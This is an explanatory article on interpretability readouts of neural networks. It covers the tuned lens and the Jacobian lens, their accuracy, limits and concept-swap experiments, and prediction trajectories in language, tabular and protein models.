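This formula doesn't include the correct next token, so training doesn't reward the translator for learning anything about the task that the model has not learned. Suppose a model always answers "dog" for a certain kind of cat picture. A probe trained on true labels does better by answering "cat" if the layer contains any usable sign of a cat, and it would then attribute to the layer an answer that the model never gives for these pictures. A translator does better by answering "dog", as the model does.

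This objective also explains why the bias falls. If training could freely shift each token's score by its own fixed amount, the best fit would make the average predicted probabilities equal the average target probabilities. The tuned lens has only one offset per number in the hidden state, far fewer than one per token, so the averages match only approximately.

Training takes 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, and a full set of translators can be trained in less than an hour on one machine with eight graphics processors. The method needs no labels, so it is easy to apply to other sequences. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) uses it on protein language models.

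### Accuracy and transfer

In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth, and its results varied less between separately trained models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it also had much less bias. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports a similar gain in another model, where a learned map raised middle-layer decoding accuracy from 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36.

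These improvements are unsurprising, since the translators start from the logit lens and are trained directly to match the final output. Tests they were not trained for are more informative.

One such test applies the translator for one layer to the states of another and measures how much the cross-entropy rises. In Pythia 12B, this transfer penalty was low overall and lowest between neighbouring layers. Pairs of layers with more similar covariance tended to have lower penalties (rank correlation −0.78). This supports using covariance to measure drift, even though it misses some kinds of drift.

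The penalty was larger when translators fitted on layers with the outlier dimensions were applied to layers without them than the other way round. The outliers appear early in the network and persist, so transfer from early to late layers worked better than the reverse. Balef and colleagues found the same asymmetry with probes on tabular models, although new features may be the reason there.

Translators can also transfer to a fine-tuned copy of a model. Belrose and colleagues combined translators trained on LLaMA 13B with the head of Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it. On conversations, the result did not differ significantly from a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On general text, the LLaMA translators increased the KL divergence from Vicuna's final output by at most 0.3 bits per byte compared with that lens. A token usually covers several bytes, so the worst case is not negligible, but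 the results suggest that fine-tuning left the basis of most layers largely unchanged.

### Erasing the directions that the lens uses

A translator could match the final output by relying on coincidences in the data, using parts of the state that the model itself ignores. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by erasing directions from the hidden state:

1. Find the direction whose erasure changes the tuned lens's output most. Erasing a direction means replacing the state's component along it with the average over the dataset.
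2. Find the next most influential direction that is perpendicular to those already found, and repeat.
3. Erase each direction from the model's own state at that layer, run the remaining layers as usual, and measure the change in the final output.

They used the average because setting a component to zero can push the state outside its normal range and cause damage unrelated to lost information.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. If the lens relied on coincidences, some directions would affect it strongly but affect the model only weakly, and none did. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens. Even the least influential directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, so the later layers use parts of the state that the lens barely uses.

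Erasing a direction could have a large effect on both outputs but change them in different ways, for example by making "dog" more likely in the lens and less likely in the model. In a second experiment, on Pythia 160M, Belrose and colleagues replaced the state's components along the ten most influential directions at each layer with those from another text. They then compared the changes in the lens's log probabilities with the changes in the model's. The changes agreed more at later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

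### The connection with model stitching

The tuned lens is a special case of model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015 to compare image networks. As *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) sets out, the researcher takes two frozen networks, cuts each at some layer, and connects the first part of one to the second part of the other:

stitched output = receiver(M(source(input)))

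M is usually a learned affine map. If the stitched network performs nearly as well as the network the receiver came from, the two layers count as functionally similar. In the tuned lens, the source and receiver come from the same model. The source is everything up to layer l, and the receiver is only the final normalization and the head.

Research on stitching gives some reason for caution about what a good fit proves. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) connected layers of small residual image networks and found that a stitch can reach high accuracy when the source layer comes later in its network than the receiving layer does, even if the two are far apart. They suspect that such stitches produce states different from those the receiver normally gets, but which happen to give similar results. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) adds that a map only needs to produce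 a small set of states sufficient for the behaviour, so its success does not show that two networks perform a task in the same way.

A tuned lens leaves less room for such substitutes because its receiver is so small. If the head is linear and has at least as many independent weight vectors as the state has dimensions, a full set of token probabilities nearly determines the normalized state. A translator that matched the final output exactly would therefore have to reproduce the final state, up to differences that the normalization removes. But this match wouldn't show how the model itself reaches that state. In Hernandez and colleagues' striking cases, the source had already done more processing than the receiver's input normally reflects, whereas a translator has to make up for layers that have not yet run.

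### When the translator runs ahead of the layer

A translator trained to predict the final answer learns both how to convert the basis and how the later layers usually respond. Suppose four texts have the same vector at the last position after layer 5, but later blocks add different information from earlier positions in each text. The final probabilities of answer B are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The readout that minimizes the average KL divergence gives B a probability of 0.7 in all four cases. This probability reflects what the later blocks typically do, and layer 5 itself need not favour B.

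*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports this problem in Anthropic's Claude models. In one prompt, the model must work out "Mars" before it can answer "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, little more than a third of the way through the network. The logit lens showed meaningless fragments of words below layer 58, but above that it showed "Mars" and "red". The logit lens, though cruder, therefore revealed the intermediate step more clearly than the tuned lens, where "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks, if at all.

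The researchers then assembled six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The tuned lens recovered fewer of these concepts than either the logit lens or the Jacobian lens, which derives its translation from the network's derivatives. On two of the sets it recovered almost nothing. In both, the chosen position was a full stop or a line break, so the next token was unlikely to be informative. The tuned lens still came closest to the model's next-token distribution at every depth, which is what its training rewards. It was a poor tool here because the researchers were looking for something other than the next token.

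The offset causes a different problem in early layers. In roughly the first third of the network, the translator's matrix barely changed its input. When the researchers removed the offset, the tuned lens and the logit lens gave almost identical readouts. The tuned lens's advantage in these layers therefore came from the offset, which is the same vector for every input.

This affects how to interpret *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), which used the tuned lens on several language models and found that frequent tokens dominate the top predictions in early layers. The models may begin with common words as rough guesses, but a translator that can extract little from a state will also produce something close to the average output, in which common tokens rank highest. A useful control would give the lens the layer's average state in place of the real one. If the same common tokens still rank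 highest, the readout contains little information about the input.

Translators also hide the drift they correct. In the A and B example, suitable translators would make the rotated network's readouts identical to the unrotated network's, so the readouts alone would not reveal the rotation. It would still show up in the matrices, the transfer penalties and the gap between the tuned lens and the logit lens. The matrices can be ambiguous, though, because each one starts as the identity. If a matrix has barely changed, the layer may already share the head's basis, or training may only have found nothing there worth translating.

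### How far the objection goes

The main reply to the worry about anticipation is that an affine map is too simple to do most of what the later layers do. For example, it cannot compute whether two numbers are equal, although the small network with one hidden layer could. If the lens gives "red" at layer 38, the state must already contain something linearly related to that answer.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) offers more direct evidence. It tests language models on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process whose correct next-token probabilities are known exactly. A tuned lens trained only on the model's final output gave predictions at intermediate layers that were closer to the correct probabilities than the final output was. Because the lens was not trained on the correct probabilities, the paper concludes that the layers themselves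 hold a nearly optimal prediction, which later computation slightly worsens. A lens that only copied the final output should not be more accurate than it, but a lens that can only approximate that output may also smooth it, and smoothing an overconfident prediction can bring it closer to the correct probabilities.

The tuned lens does sometimes show intermediate steps. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* follows a model as it completes a phrase about the "best of times" with "worst". Through the tuned lens, one unit in layer 5 decodes to "opposite", a plausible step toward the answer, and "worst" ranks first only in layers 9 to 11. The tuned lens showed this process about six layers earlier than the logit lens did. The researcher decoded the contributions of single units, where the model's eventual output may be less likely to obscure everything else.

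Word lists decoded in this way need a comparison with random vectors. Belrose and colleagues scored how similar in meaning the top tokens were for vectors that a small Pythia model's feed-forward steps write into the state:

| Vectors | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| From the model | 0.0796 | 0.1630 |
| Randomly shuffled | 0.0688 | 0.1532 |

The tuned lens doubles the score for both real and shuffled vectors, and the difference between them hardly changes. A coherent list of words may therefore come from the translator.

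*Understanding AI from the Inside* also warns that the learned maps may obscure intermediate steps. A tuned-lens readout is best understood as the closest affine estimate of the final output from a given state, not as the output the model would produce if it stopped there.

### How much information the trajectories carry

If translators did nothing except anticipate the final answer, the readouts from all layers together would contain no more information than the final output. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured this in three models that answer questions about images. They used 2,400 computer-generated scenes with three to ten simple objects, plus noisy versions, and asked whether a certain object was present. They recorded the tuned lens's scores for "Yes" and "No" at every layer, then fitted linear probes to recover other facts about the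 scene from this trajectory. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the results on scenes that did contain the object were:

| Input to the probe | Object's colour, accuracy | Object's size, accuracy | Number of other objects, average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Final scores for "Yes" and "No" | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| Tuned-lens scores for "Yes" and "No", all layers | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
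| As many final scores as the trajectory has | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.27 |
| Best hidden state | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

The trajectory contains far more information about the scene than the two final scores do, including some about objects the question never mentions. The translators are therefore not just repeating the final answer at every layer. The colour result is less surprising than it looks, because the question often names the colour.

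The comparison with two final scores is also somewhat unfair, since the trajectory has two scores for each of several dozen layers. When Fedzechkina and colleagues matched the number of scores by adding the final scores of other high-scoring tokens, the probe recovered the colour better from the final scores than from the trajectory, and the size equally well from both. It still counted the other objects slightly better from the trajectory. At any single intermediate layer, the tuned-lens scores almost always predicted the scene's properties worse than the final scores did.

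## Using the network's own derivatives as the translation

A tuned lens learns its translator from the model's final output, so it can show an answer that the layer itself does not yet favour. The Jacobian lens calculates its translator from the network itself, by measuring how small changes to a layer's state affect the final state and averaging the results over many texts. Anthropic published it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and tested it on decoder-only language models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

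### A two-by-two Jacobian

Each entry in a Jacobian, or matrix of derivatives, is the rate at which one output changes when one input changes slightly. Suppose the layers after layer l turn the state (x, y) into the final state (x + 2y, xy). The state (3, 1) becomes (5, 3), and the Jacobian there is:

| Final number | Change per unit of x | Change per unit of y |
|---|---|---|
| x + 2y | 1 | 2 |
| xy | 1 | 3 |

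If x and y both grow by 0.1, the Jacobian predicts that the final numbers will grow by 0.3 and 0.4, but they actually grow by 0.3 and 0.41. The prediction is only approximate because a Jacobian treats the function as linear near one point.

The Jacobian also depends on the state. At (1, 1) its second row is (1, 1) instead of (1, 3). Averaging the two Jacobians gives a matrix with both rows equal to (1, 2).

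### From many Jacobians to one matrix per layer

In a decoder-only model, the state at position t can affect the final state at that position and at every later one. The lens matrix for layer l is

J_l = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(l, t) over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

Anthropic's researchers used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like that used in pretraining. For Sonnet 4.5, they took the derivatives of the second-to-last layer's state, because including the last block sometimes made the readouts noisier. The readout is then

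Jacobian lens_l = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

where W_U is the head's weight matrix. Setting J_l to the identity gives the ordinary logit lens.

Averaging matters because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes a concept's general effect with its use in that prompt. Suppose that strengthening "spider" in a middle layer always raises the score of the word "spider" by 0.5, in the current prediction or a later one. On one prompt in 100, which asks how many legs a spider has, it also raises the score of "eight" by 2. Averaged over all 100 prompts, the effects are 0.5 for "spider" and 0.02 for "eight", so the lens labels the direction "spider".

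The method needs no labels or training, but for each prompt it needs one backward pass through the network for every number in the hidden state. In Anthropic's tests, ten prompts were enough for the lens to beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens. So few prompts can be enough because even one prompt of 128 tokens contains 8,256 pairs of positions to average over.

J_l h_l does not estimate the final state. In the example, multiplying the Jacobian at (3, 1) by the state gives (5, 6), but the final state is (5, 3). A first-order approximation would start from the final state of a reference input and add the Jacobian times the difference from that input. The lens omits the constant part of this approximation, so, like the logit lens, it leaves out the average contribution that a tuned lens supplies with its offset.

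The order of the steps also matters. *REVEAL* (2026) notes that averaging these Jacobians differs from averaging the derivatives of the scores, because the effect of normalization depends on the context.

### Derivatives compared with a fitted translator

A tuned lens estimates the model's next output, while the Jacobian lens estimates what a state tends to make the model output, now or later, across many contexts. Suppose two numbers in a state are always equal, but the later layers use only the first. A fitted translator can rely on either number, but the Jacobian lens ignores the second because the derivative with respect to it is zero.

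*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) connects the averaged Jacobian to the best linear readout through an identity of the type introduced by the statistician Charles Stein. For a single input with a Gaussian distribution, the average derivative of a function equals the slope of its best straight-line fit. For example, if x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the function x³ has an average derivative of 3 and a best-fit slope of 3. If x is instead −1 or 1 with equal probability, the average derivative is still 3 but the best-fit slope is 1. The two can also differ in a real network, because hidden states are not exactly Gaussian and are correlated with states at other positions, which a derivative holds fixed but a fitted translator does not.

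In the prompt where the model must work out "Mars" before answering "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". It also recovered more unspoken intermediate concepts than the other two lenses in all six of Anthropic's prompt sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step facts and word associations, and larger for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and misspelled words. But it was the worst of the three at predicting the next token through most of the network.

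The Anthropic paper presents the lens as a correction for changes of basis between layers, but this may explain only part of its advantage. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's request, reports that versions counting only effects on the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens in these tests, and that most of the improvement came from including later positions. The review adds that the current-position version still seemed better than the logit lens in earlier layers, though the scores do not capture this well.

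### Readouts by depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic reports results for 25 evenly spaced layers, numbered from 0 to 100 so that each number is a percentage of the depth.

| Depth | Typical readout |
|---|---|
| First third | noise |
| About 38 to 92 | concepts related to the task, often absent from both prompt and output |
| Last few layers | the next token |

In one example, the researchers asked the model to evaluate 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting that hung "crookedly". At the token "ook", the readout went from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" and then "seven". In the final layers it switched to "edly", the next token the model had to write.

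The lens's next-token accuracy and the persistence of its top concept across positions change at about the same depths. The lens almost never predicts the next token in the early layers, does so slightly more often in the middle layers, and improves sharply at the end. In the middle layers, the top concept also tends to stay the same from one position to the next, as one would expect if it describes the task rather than the current word.

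The readout covers only a small part of the state. In the middle layers, about 25 token directions were typically active above chance, and together they explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would.

The noise in the first third of the layers could mean that those layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or that the lens cannot read them. To look for a change at the same depth without the lens, the researchers replaced a country's input vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors, using 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. In early layers, the state moved smoothly from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about layer 38, it jumped between them at a threshold. The boundary therefore reflects a real change in the network, but early layers may still contain concepts that another readout could name.

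The paper compares the middle layers to the global workspace, from a neuroscientific theory of how information becomes available for conscious report. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on that comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* The readouts do not depend on it.

### Swapping one concept for another

If the model uses the concepts in the readout, changing one of them should change the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle layers show "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, "8". When Anthropic's researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the top answer became "6".

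The swap uses the rows of W_U J_l, each of which is a direction for one token. Suppose the state is

3 × spider + 0.5 × ant + rest

where the rest is perpendicular to both directions. The researchers exchange the two coefficients to get

0.5 × spider + 3 × ant + rest

and let the model continue. They make this change at every position of the prompt, over a range of layers.

They tested 50 two-step questions, each time choosing the replacement at random from the same category as the original concept. A swap counted as successful if the model's top answer became the one that fits the replacement:

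| Model | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% |

In successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answer directly, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. If the "spider" direction worked only because it overlaps with the direction for "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

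A follow-up test on 90 questions represented each intermediate concept by averaging states from prompts that imply it, without using the lens. A combination of 25 lens directions typically explained only 10–15% of the variance of this representation. Swapping the part they explained changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for swapping the rest. The lens directions therefore affected these answers more than their share of the variance would suggest.

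### Limits of the method

The lens can identify only concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a model's input, appears as two tokens that the reader has to connect. A concept without a short name may not appear clearly.

Another limitation, according to the Anthropic paper, is that the readout is an unstructured list. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear, but the lens doesn't show how the model relates them. The researchers also can't make sense of some readouts, even in the middle layers, and have not measured how often this happens.

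The lens is also only a first-order approximation. It describes the average effect of very small changes, whereas a swap makes a large change in one context. In a broader test with countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. They failed most often where the original concept was weak in the readout, perhaps because its single-token direction did not match the one the model was using.

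### Replications on open models

The outside reviewer was convinced that models store intermediate results in a form the lens can partly read, but expected many false positives and recommended using the lens more to suggest hypotheses than to confirm them. The reviewer also expected errors to matter more in interventions, because removing a slightly wrong direction leaves some of the concept in place and disturbs other information.

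The reviewer and two collaborators fitted a lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open language model, using 25 prompts. They had to write new test questions, so the comparison with Anthropic's results is not exact.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Multilingual prompts | replicated for both reading and swapping |
| Misspelled words | replicated |
| Word associations | low scores, though relevant words ranked well above others |
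| Two-step facts | swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
| Poetry and arithmetic | failed |

The result for two-step facts matters most here. If swapping "Paris" works better than swapping "France", the effect of "France" may come from its similarity to "Paris". The reviewer suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included many such pairs. The experiment therefore does not confirm that Qwen computes the intermediate concept first. The reviewer thinks the failures on poetry and arithmetic may be due to experimental error or the model's weaker abilities.

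Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, offers fitted lenses for 36 models with up to 70 billion parameters. On a Qwen model, the lens shows "spiders" as the top entry for the question about the animal that spins webs. Swaps in smaller models easily overshoot and work better when applied to fewer layers.

Murphy and Brostow (2026) ran a broader test in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. They added the lens direction for a word to the states halfway through 19 open language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of the models, this made the word the top prediction for 92–100% of the 300 words tested. The lens also predicted the side effects on other words fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.70. These results support using the averaged derivatives to describe what the directions do, but they don't test whether the lens correctly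 reads what a state already contains.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested the lens on a two-layer transformer trained on sequences with known hidden causes. Without being given those causes, the lens separated independent patterns associated with them.

One test on GPT-2 compared how highly the Jacobian lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own top next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better at every layer of GPT-2 small and at nearly every layer of GPT-2 medium. In Anthropic's results, the Jacobian lens was also the worst at predicting the next token.

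The Jacobian lens should have an advantage at predicting tokens further ahead, but in the same test it did worse there too, at all five distances. Fitting it on 150 sequences instead of 30 changed little. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved its next-token ranks about twentyfold, but it still did worse at every layer.

The failure is evidence against using the lens to predict text in small models. It doesn't show whether the lens can find intermediate concepts in GPT-2 that don't appear in its output, because the test didn't measure this. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves less for a translation to correct.

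### Encoders with other kinds of heads

Murphy and Brostow have applied the method to image and video classifiers, whose heads produce classes instead of words. For 19 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, they made three changes:

- The weights for each class replace the weights for each token.
- The derivatives are those of the final CLS vector with respect to the image patches, averaged over patches and 1,000 images.
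- There is no condition that the output must come later than the input, because every patch can affect the answer.

For video classifiers, a pooled vector for the whole clip replaces CLS, and the average runs over time as well as space. The matrix J_l doesn't have to be square, so the method can connect layers of different widths, which a frozen head alone cannot do. One of the video models was a convolutional network.

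Murphy and Brostow used these matrices to compare and steer models, but did not report each layer's answer for individual images. They found a direction for each class and added it to the image patches at 73% of the depth. This raised that class's score by 13.5 relative to the average of the other classes, so the directions affect the classifier's answer. Their average of derivatives covers only the patches, so reading an answer from the CLS vector at each layer would require a separate average of derivatives with respect to that vector.

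The results also depend on the head. Murphy and Brostow fitted linear classifiers to 14 image encoders trained without labels. The class directions in these encoders were less similar to the word directions in language models than were the class directions from encoders with randomized blocks. But a video encoder also trained without labels matched the supervised models well when its classifier had four attention layers. A head added after training can therefore work, though a linear one may not give useful directions.

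*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) keeps a language head but follows the derivatives further back, from the text positions of a vision-language model's decoder to the patches in its image encoder. It also drops the condition on order, because patches and text tokens belong to different sequences.

A tabular model such as TabPFN-3 would need a larger change, because its head compares rows with one another. A researcher could multiply the states of all the rows by J_l before giving them to the head, but labelled and unlabelled rows might need different matrices.

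Even with these changes, the lens may be less useful in a classifier than in a language model. It could identify only the classes, so an intermediate feature such as "has wings" would have no direction of its own. A classifier also has only one output, whereas most of the lens's advantage over the logit lens in Anthropic's tests came from later outputs.

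## How predictions change with depth

A prediction trajectory is the series of predictions that a readout produces at successive layers for one input. Researchers usually reduce trajectories to a few numbers before comparing layers, inputs or models, but two common measures can rank the same layers differently.

### Five measures of one trajectory

Suppose a five-layer network classifies a picture of a cat, and a readout at each layer gives these probabilities:

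| Layer | Cat | Dog | Horse | Top answer correct | Rank of final answer | KL(final‖layer) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 | no | 3 | 0.69 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | yes | 1 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 | no | 2 | 0.43 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | yes | 1 | 0.26 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | yes | 1 | 0 | 0.61 |

Accuracy is the share of inputs for which a layer's top answer is correct. Because it averages over inputs, it can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose a network classifies one picture correctly only at layers 1 and 3, and another at every layer except those two. Accuracy over the two pictures is then 50% at every layer, even though both predictions change between layers.

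The rank of the final answer shows how highly each layer places the network's eventual choice, whether or not that choice is correct. It does not reflect margins. For example, "cat" ranks first at both layer 4 and layer 5, even though its probability rises from 0.45 to 0.80.

KL divergence uses the whole distribution, but it can be low at a layer whose top answer is about to change. For example, layer 2 has a lower KL divergence from the final output than layer 4 does, yet the top answer changes after layer 2 and not after layer 4.

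Entropy, −Σ p_i ln p_i, measures how evenly a layer spreads its probability across the classes. With three classes, it ranges from 0 for complete certainty to ln 3, or about 1.10, for an even spread. It does not depend on which class gets which probability, so layers 3 and 4 have the same entropy although one favours "dog" and the other "cat".

Stabilization depth is the first layer from which the top answer stays the same as the final one, which is layer 4 here. It does not measure confidence or correctness, and a single late switch between two nearly tied classes can move the stabilization depth to the end of the network. Computing it also requires the final answer, so it cannot serve as a rule for stopping the network early.

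A readout that always outputs "cat" would have a stabilization depth of 1 for every picture the network finally classifies as a cat. Early stabilization is therefore interesting only if the early readouts are also accurate.

### Original and retrained decoders in six tabular models

Tabular models offer the best evidence on what a rise in these measures means, because researchers have applied both frozen and refitted heads to the same layers. Balef and colleagues did so for six models on 49 binary classification tasks. For each layer, they trained a copy of the model's own decoder for another 102,400 steps on synthetic tables, keeping the rest of the model frozen. The new decoders never trained on the 49 test tasks, so each had to learn a way of reading its layer that works for any table, whereas a probe fitted to one dataset can learn that dataset's classes.

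The retrained decoders scored well from early layers in all six models. Their scores rose abruptly and, in some models, such as TabPFN-2.5, then kept improving in small steps. The original decoder reached the same level at later layers and improved in sudden jumps. Its ROC-AUC and balanced accuracy jumped at different layers.

ROC-AUC is the probability that a readout gives a random row of one class a higher score for that class than it gives a random row of the other. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each class. If a readout gives class A a probability of 0.4 for every row of class A and 0.2 for every row of class B, its ROC-AUC is 1. But class B always has the higher probability, so the readout assigns every row to B and its balanced accuracy is 0.5. Adding a constant to the score for A would correct this without any new information about the rows.

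The original decoder roughly followed this pattern. From the middle layers onwards it matched the retrained decoders in ROC-AUC, but its balanced accuracy was much lower and jumped only in later layers. Balef and colleagues call this last stage prediction calibration. They found an equivalent in six tasks that require predicting a number, where the rank correlation with the true values levelled off while the errors kept shrinking.

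### Separating a better fit from new computation

A sudden rise in a frozen head's accuracy can have at least two causes. The layer may have computed something new, or it may only have moved existing information into a form that the head can use. A refitted head helps to tell them apart, as these invented accuracies for two neighbouring layers show:

| What the later layer does | Frozen head | Refitted head |
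|---|---|---|
| Changes the form only | 0.60 → 0.85 | 0.85 → 0.85 |
| Computes something new | 0.60 → 0.85 | 0.60 → 0.85 |
| Both | 0.60 → 0.85 | 0.75 → 0.85 |

The frozen head gives the same result in all three cases. In the third, the refitted head already reaches 0.75 before the jump, so 15 points of the frozen head's 25-point gain come from a better fit and the other 10 from new computation.

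By this test, the early jump in the tabular models is at least partly due to new computation, because the retrained decoders also improve abruptly. In TabPFNv2 and TabPFN-2.5, the original decoder keeps improving after the retrained ones have levelled off, so the later improvement comes from the representations becoming a better fit for the original decoder.

As with any probe, the result depends on how powerful the refitted head is, so "new computation" here means only that the layer made information available to this type of head. Balef and colleagues also trained on the synthetic tables developed for TabICL, which may suit the other models less well and make their early layers look worse than they are.

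Gong and colleagues made the same comparison on TabPFN-3 with a linear readout, which they fitted separately for each layer and dataset. The accuracies at layers 2 and 23 were part of the evidence that the model's head misses some information in the early layers. The results for the layers in between show where the two readouts differ. Log loss is another name for the cross-entropy that probes minimize, so lower is better.

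| Layer | Frozen head, accuracy | Fitted readout, accuracy | Frozen head, log loss | Fitted readout, log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.804 | 0.822 | 0.490 | 0.459 |
| 5 | 0.831 | 0.832 | 0.434 | 0.464 |
| 8 | 0.845 | 0.831 | 0.409 | 0.460 |
| 9 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.402 | 0.414 |
| 13 | 0.848 | 0.847 | 0.408 | 0.409 |
| 17 | 0.859 | 0.847 | 0.396 | 0.421 |
| 19 | 0.856 | 0.854 | 0.393 | 0.410 |
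| 21 | 0.868 | 0.842 | 0.348 | 0.446 |
| 23 | 0.874 | 0.856 | 0.284 | 0.466 |

Between layers 2 and 9, the frozen head gains 4.4 percentage points and the fitted readout gains 2.0, so new computation and a better fit both seem to contribute. Between layers 9 and 19, the frozen head gains only 0.8 points and the fitted readout 1.2. Over the last four layers, the frozen head gains another 1.8 points and the fitted readout only 0.2. The fitted readout drops by 1.2 points at layer 21 and then recovers, so differences of about a point are not reliable.

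The frozen head and the fitted readout differ more in log loss. Over the last four layers, the frozen head's log loss falls from 0.393 to 0.284, which means the typical probability it assigns to the correct class rises from about 0.67 to 0.75. The fitted readout's log loss gets worse, possibly because a classifier fitted on few rows becomes overconfident when the classes lie far apart, and log loss penalizes confident errors heavily.

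A measure that needs no trained head also suggests that the states change form in the last layers. On the 105 datasets with more than two classes, Gong and colleagues averaged the states of the labelled rows in each class and compared every unlabelled row with these averages. The gap in cosine similarity between the two closest classes grew from 0.147 at layer 20 to 0.247 at layer 23, and the share of rows closest to the correct class rose from 73.9% to 77.0%. The last layers therefore gather the classes into more distinct clusters. This helps TabPFN-3's head, which predicts from the similarity between rows, but does little for a linear classifier that could already separate the classes.

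### Early answers and late changes in TabPFN-3

Gong and colleagues also followed the frozen head's answer through all 24 layers for 105,801 rows from 272 datasets. They sorted the trajectories into five patterns:

| Pattern | Share of rows |
|---|---|
| Final class already on top at layer 9, at most one change over all layers | 72.2% |
| Final class on top at layer 9, more than one change | 15.8% |
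| Another class at layer 9, final class at layer 13 | 5.3% |
| Same class at layers 9 and 13, another at the end | 5.8% |
| Anything else | 1.0% |

Early-stable predictions, the first kind, cannot change after layer 9, because leaving the final class and returning to it would take two changes. Some rows in the second group may also have settled by then, so 72.2% is the minimum share of rows settled by layer 9. Across the two groups combined, the top answer at layer 9 matches the final one for 88.0% of all rows. The frozen head is already fairly accurate at that layer, so this agreement is not just due to a constant answer.

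The network can keep changing the state after the answer has settled. Gong and colleagues checked this on early-stable rows from the 60 datasets that had the largest share of them. In these rows, 69.2% of all movement between successive layers came after layer 9, a stretch that contains 14 of the 23 steps. They also counted the perpendicular directions needed to account for 90% of the variation between rows. The average rose from 22.8 at layer 9 to 28.0 at layer 20, then fell to 13.3 at layer 23. Most of the late clustering therefore happens to rows whose predicted class no longer changes.

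Predictions settled later on harder datasets. The researchers measured difficulty by the model's own final accuracy and split the datasets into three equal groups. The early-stable share was 86.3% in the easiest group and 54.2% in the hardest. The rank correlation between error rate and average stabilization depth was 0.775, but it fell to 0.361 when they instead measured accuracy relative to always guessing the most common class. Part of the original correlation probably came from datasets with one dominant class, where a constant answer is both accurate and stable.

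Within a dataset, the predicted class changed more often for ambiguous rows. To measure ambiguity, Gong and colleagues used the original table and divided each row's distance to the nearest row of another class by its distance to the nearest row of its own class. A ratio below 1 means the nearest neighbour belongs to a different class. The median ratio was 1.52 for early-stable rows and 0.81 for rows in the last pattern.

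Ambiguous rows also gained the most accuracy between layers 9 and 23, because they had many more errors to correct at layer 9. However, the network corrected a smaller share of those errors, 30.4% among the most ambiguous rows compared with 50.2% among the clearest. It also kept a smaller share of its correct answers on ambiguous rows, 83.2% compared with 95.9%.

### Protein language models

Protein language models read sequences of amino acids in much the same way as language models read text. *From Words to Amino Acids* compares 26 models from seven families:

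| Training task | Families |
|---|---|
| Predicting hidden amino acids | ESM2, ESM3, Profluent-E1 |
| Restoring corrupted sequences in steps (diffusion) | DPLM, DPLM2 |
| Predicting the next amino acid | ProGen2, ProGen3 |

The study fitted a tuned lens to each model and applied it to 40 protein sequences. In most families, the lens's top prediction matched the final one fairly often in the early layers, and the rate of agreement stayed steady through much of the network. KL divergence from the final output changed little at first and fell more clearly in later layers. The study concludes that the top prediction is often fixed well before the last layer, but does not specify at which layer this happens.

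ESM2 fits this description less well. Its agreement is lower in the early layers and rises towards the end, and the larger versions gain most in the final layers.

The early agreement is easy to overinterpret. Proteins use only about 20 amino acids, so a readout with little information will match the final prediction far more often than it would with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. A tuned lens can also predict the later layers' output. The KL divergence has to reach zero at the last layer, so part of its late fall is guaranteed.

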